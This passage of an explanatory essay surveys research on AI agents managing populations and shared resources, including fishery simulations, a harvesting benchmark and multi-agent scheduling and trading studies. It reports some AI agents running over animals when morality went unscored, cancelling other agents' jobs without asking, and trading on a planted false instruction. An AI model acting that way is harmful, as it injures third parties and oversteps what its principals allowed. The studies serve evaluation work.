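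Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also compared the fishing agent's quotas with the real catches of Argentine hake, whose stocks fell steeply between 1986 and 2014. The agent would have set quotas below those catches in most years and eventually closed the fishery. We can't tell from this whether the hake would have recovered, because the stock figures reflect the fishing that actually took place.

The agents were tested in the same simulators they trained in, so these experiments measure how well they optimise, not how well they cope with a wrong model. Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* that "model-free" reinforcement learning could help where the data can't identify the right ecological model. Adaptive management usually compares only a few simple models. On the Tallapoosa River in the United States,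 for example, the formal analysis reduced a whole river community to three states and four patterns of water release from a dam. An agent could instead train in a wide range of simulations.

A "model-free" agent builds no explicit model of its own, but if it trains in a simulator, it still learns from the simulator's assumptions. An agent trained on a thousand populations of the Beverton–Holt type would never have encountered a cull that raised the count.

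*Spread of Chronic Wasting Disease under Stochastic Environmental Conditions and its Control* (2026) describes an agent that sets hunting rates to control a fatal infection in simulated deer. With hunting as its only control, the agent learned to hunt more, and reduced both the number of infected animals and the amount of pathogen in the environment by more than 99%. Whether the policy would work outside the simulation depends on how real survivors behave. Badgers seem to mix more after a cull, and an agent trained in a simulator without such a response could learn to cull heavily even where culling spreads the disease.

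*Reinforcement Learning for Control of Non-Markovian Cellular Population Dynamics* (2024) describes an agent that decides when to dose a population of cells that can become resistant to the drug. The agent learned to give the drug in rapid pulses, which kept the resistant share within a controllable range, and it outperformed the other dosing schemes it was compared with. This problem resembles the evolution of the bass in Little Moose Lake more than the rebound of the crabs at Seadrift. The agent had a large advantage over the bass managers because it could practise repeatedly against the same kind of resistance.

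### Fisheries with known rules

Language models usually face such tasks without special training. In GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and co-workers introduced in 2024, five agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk. If they catch H tons from a stock of S, the next month's stock is

min(100, 2(S − H)).

In GovSim, the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons of fish remain. The agents do best if each takes 10 tons a month, for 120 tons each over a year. This tests cooperation because any agent can gain in the short run by taking more.

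Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) ran the fishery with 12 models in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fish stock for all 12 months, while the other nine depleted it within about two. With a hint about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, GPT-4o-mini's fishery lasted 12 months instead of one. This suggests that at least some agents overfished because they had not worked out the consequences, not because they were unwilling to cooperate.

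The same study includes the GovSim task closest to pest control. Agents share a house in which rubbish builds up, and each must spend effort removing it. Eight of 11 models lasted the full 12 months in every run, compared with only three of the same 11 in the fishery. The two tasks are mathematically equivalent, so the difference must come from how the models respond to the way each task is described. For example, they sometimes proposed taking turns to remove the rubbish, but never proposed taking turns to fish.

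Two other papers show how simple the simulated fishery is. *Theory of Scene* (2026) includes in its prompt the rule that surviving fish double up to a cap of 100, and each agent then asks for 10 tons. In *Kant-Q* (2026), basic learning programs that explore together match the exact mathematical solution.

The doubling rule also prevents overcompensation, because leaving fewer fish in the lake can never produce more fish the next month. In the Ricker model, leaving fewer animals sometimes does produce more. Success at GovSim is therefore no evidence of how an agent would handle a pest that rebounds.

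In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) made the lake's capacity shrink and let the agents pass laws, which they wrote as short computer programs. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round. Rehm ran eight models five times each and counted the runs in which the group lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved.

| Lake's final capacity | Sustainable catch (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
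|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The apparent benefit of laws in the first row could be due to chance, because the p-value is 0.21 after correction for the six comparisons. In the smallest lake, the sustainable catch would feed only four agents. Agents often proposed expelling a named member, but passed 1.6% of those proposals. When Rehm let the models reason at length, success in the smallest lake rose to 27.5%.

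This is a demanding test of cooperation that also requires some planning ahead. But the lake shrinks on a fixed schedule whatever the agents do, and the remaining fish still double. The agents have to cope with a decline, but their fishing never has the opposite effect on the population from the one they expect.

### Restraint

An agent can also do harm on its own by continuing to increase a quantity past the point where more is useful. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on tasks such as keeping a randomly fluctuating quantity near a target. Each model did every task ten times, for 100 steps per run, and could see its past actions and a separate score for each objective.

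Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to control, but with two they often began well and then drifted. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to 100 for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one until it was more than 200 too high. In another run, the excess reached 10,978. Adding a unit earned one point, but each unit of a large excess lost the agent ten points at every step, so it could see from its scores that it was losing heavily. In a task that rewarded a balance between two growing totals, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one of them for the last 90 steps of a run.

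Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may start to copy their own recent actions instead of responding to the situation. A cull that continues mainly because it happened last year would be a similar failure. They report striking runs but no overall rates, so readers can't tell how common the drift is. Both models were also old by 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) tested in *HarvestBench* whether AI models would avoid killing animals as a side effect of another task. Nine models each drove two tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the way, the program had the model choose between driving over it, which used no extra fuel, and going around it, which usually used two units. The tractors had more than enough fuel to finish the harvest without killing anything.

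In one version, the instructions listed morality as part of the crew's score but didn't define it. The models drove over the animal in anywhere from 0.4% of encounters (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 98.8% (GPT-4o mini). All nine avoided nearly all the rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they interpreted the choice correctly. When Brazilek and colleagues removed the morality criterion, the six reasoning models with comparable results drove over at least 84% of the animals, and Terra's rate rose from 0.4% to 100%.

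The effect of the moral instruction was also easily weakened. Adding four lines about how the tractor works raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18%. Telling Sonnet that how it treated animals counted towards the score reduced the rate to less than 1%. The models could evidently spare animals, but whether most of them did depended on the task's wording. Side-effect penalties aim to reduce this dependence.

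*HarvestBench* makes one side effect unusually easy to notice, because the program pauses and names the animal. The tractors could also take corn from a neighbour's field, but the program did not pause to ask about that. The moral instruction did not significantly change how much corn they took. Harm from pest control is more like the corn-taking, since Queensland's sugar growers faced no such prompt before their pest control poisoned monitor lizards.

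### Discovering that the model is wrong

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests model misspecification much more directly. It uses 80 generated hidden systems from 20 fields, including ecology, physics and chemistry. An agent can run limited experiments on a system and must write equations for it, while a separate program estimates the coefficients. The final equations must predict the results of experiments the agent never saw, including interventions and much longer runs.

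In one ecological system, the agent can measure two populations, change how fast a nutrient arrives, add animals, or hold a population fixed. The populations compete only indirectly, through two hidden resources, each of which feeds one population and is depleted by the other. Equations that contain only the two populations will be wrong whatever their coefficients.

GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while seven other models solved between 17 and 24 each. To find out why agents failed, Ji and colleagues fitted the true equations, with unknown coefficients, to the data from each failed investigation. In 268 of 490 failures (55%), the fitted equations passed, which means the agent had collected the right data but chosen the wrong structure for its equations.

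Poor data alone may not explain the other failures. For systems that GPT had solved, Ji and colleagues fitted the other agents' failed equations to GPT's data, and only 11 of 197 then passed. The agents also tended to choose revisions that fitted their existing data better over those that predicted better. One of DeepSeek's models of an ecological system had 76% less error than an earlier version on the experiments DeepSeek had run, but its predictions were wildly wrong when both populations started outside the tested range. A manager faces the same danger when a cull pushes a population to a size nobody has seen it reach before.

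These agents had to predict the systems but not manage them. They also knew that their task was to find the structure, whereas a pest manager may have no reason to doubt the current model. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested what agents do when the information they rely on is out of date.

Sixteen agents each had a job to send to one of two computer servers. Server A had failed and then recovered, but a delayed report still listed its capacity as zero. Server B could handle only two jobs a round. In one experiment, 12 jobs remained when A recovered. If all 12 agents chose B, each had a one in six chance of success, so an agent gave up little by trying A. The agents never chose A in 1,152 decisions made with either the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules.

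Ezaki and colleagues then added 69 words explaining that A could recover. When the report also labelled its figures as delayed, 58% of GPT-6 Luna's choices and 99% of Claude Haiku 5.5's went to A. With a more compact report, only about 1% did. The agents could explore, but they needed to know that the world could have changed and to see clearly that their information was old. The managers at Little Moose Lake could have made the same mistake by relying on an outdated growth rate.

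### Many agents in one system

Learning the truth did not solve the whole problem in the server experiment. In another part of it, nine jobs remained, and A could handle six and B two. After the agents saw proof that A worked, all nine of the Haiku agents that knew A could recover chose it. Each choice was a sensible response to the evidence, but because they all chose A, B stayed idle and they completed six jobs instead of the possible eight.

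A warning can have a similar effect. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, told 50 GPT agents that others might follow a routing tip. The agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. The warning raised average travel time from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In this experiment, though, the researchers were in the position of the crab trappers, and the agents were the population that responded.

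Agents that work for different people have to cooperate as well as predict one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everybody with teams in which each person had a separate agent, using 77 scenarios and five models. The table gives results for two of the models as a percentage of the best possible outcome. In these results, the agents in each team could send messages.

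| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic's calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. Some other models cancelled or reduced their neighbours' jobs without asking. Such failures can be avoided. The clinic teams outperformed the single agent when they were clearly told to book urgent patients the same day and given two other rules.

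A single agent considers the outcome for the whole group, but its mistakes also affect everyone. Using many agents does not remove that risk if they all reason the same way.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this in simulated financial markets. They split each trade into a part that responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder r. If the remainders of N traders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is

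(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding traders reduces the first term but not the second. In a test of seven models, a single model's variance was 0.021, and diversifying across any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010, about half that level.

Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, whether or not both models came from the same company. The evidence for this trend is weaker than it looks, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs.

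Ross and colleagues then let language models trade alongside others that bought and sold at random. Prices followed the true value more closely as the share of language models rose. In another condition, every agent read comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. The average pricing error in markets of only language models was then five to seven times as large as in markets of only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades moved the price in the right direction 42% of the time.

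This shows that a false belief shared by all the agents can turn a helpful population into a harmful one. Sonnet was the most capable of the three models in the market and did worst at choosing the direction, but three models are too few to establish that better models make markets riskier. The comments also included a bad instruction, to trade on the lower value, and some of the damage may have come from agents following it.

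### Testing an agent on a population that rebounds

There seems to be no published test in which an AI agent has to control a population that overcompensates. *PestMA* (Shi and Yuan, 2025) tested a system of language models on pest management. The system made the right decision in 86.8% of cases, and in 92.6% after one of the models had checked the advice. But these figures measure the accuracy of the decisions, not their effect on pests.

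Researchers could build such a test from the Ricker and Beverton–Holt models. Suppose an agent manages a pest on ten islands for 20 years. Its goal is to keep the count before each annual cull as low as possible, and it may kill up to half of the animals each year. In some runs the pests follow the Ricker model with r = 1.5, and in others they follow the Beverton–Holt model with the same growth rate at low numbers. Before any culling, each island has about 1,000 animals in both cases.

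If the pests follow the Beverton–Holt model, the agent should cull as much as the limit allows, which brings the count down to 713. In the Ricker model, the same cull raises the count to 1,076, and the best steady policy is not to cull at all. The limit matters because without it an agent could succeed in either model by culling heavily enough to wipe out the population.

A careful agent could learn a lot in one year by culling half the animals on one island. The next count would be about 818 under the Beverton–Holt model and 1,058 under the Ricker model. If counts have a standard error of 100, a count equal to either prediction would favour that model by about 18 to 1. Culling five islands and leaving five alone would also protect against mistaking a good year for an effect of the cull. An agent that culled everywhere at once might see the numbers rise and decide to cull more.

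The researchers could also vary what the agent knows by giving it the equations, telling it only that culls sometimes increase numbers, or telling it nothing. The server experiment suggests that even a short hint could make a large difference. If it did, success with the hint would be weak evidence that the agent would succeed without it. In a simulator, unlike in a real lagoon, the researchers can run the same population without the cull and calculate M₀ exactly for scoring.

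### Traps that recognise animals

In the field, AI usually does a narrower job. The Felixer, an Australian device developed by the ecologist John Read and colleagues, stands beside a path and uses sensors to distinguish cats from other animals. It squirts poisonous gel onto a cat's fur, and the cat swallows it while grooming. Since the cat doesn't have to enter a trap or take bait, the device may work on wary cats like the newcomers that avoided traps in Tasmania.

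Katherine Moseby and co-workers tested 20 Felixers in a fenced paddock of 26 km² in South Australia. They reported in 2020 that the number of cats fell by about two-thirds in six weeks. The fence kept other cats from moving in, so the trial shows that the device can kill cats quickly, but not how long the effect would last on open land.

In the simple immigration model from earlier, a fence could reduce the population more than a better device could. Doubling the killing rate on open land would reduce the population only from 80 to 67, whereas blocking most movement would reduce it to 17 with the same device.

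Recognition errors can matter even when they are rare. Suppose a device fires at 80% of the cats that pass and only 0.1% of other animals, but other animals pass 500 times as often. With these invented figures, it would fire at five other animals for every eight cats. The Felixer has a second safeguard in parts of Australia, because many native animals tolerate its poison, 1080, much better than cats do, but dogs are very sensitive to it.

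The device's random misses matter little, because most cats will pass it again. But cats that it never recognises, or that never walk past it, are like the rats that live where no bait falls.

In New Zealand, NZ AutoTraps has developed a self-resetting trap with a camera that recognises target animals. The camera is meant to protect native birds such as the kea, an inquisitive mountain parrot. Zero Invasive Predators, a conservation organisation, uses image-recognition cameras to detect predators returning to areas it has cleared in South Westland. Its staff clear the land mainly by dropping poison from the air, and they use rivers and mountains as barriers. When a camera detects a predator, they try to remove it before it can breed. Reinvasion is a constant risk wherever animals can cross the boundary, and rats have turned up again on Wellington's Miramar Peninsula since the Predator Free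 Wellington project cleared it.

In all these programmes, the AI identifies the animal, while people choose the species and the boundary, and decide where to place the devices and how to respond to a sighting. Better recognition alone would not have prevented the backfire at Seadrift, where the traps caught the right species. But if the trappers had known that adult crabs were eating the young, traps that could judge a crab's size could have helped them spare some of the adults.
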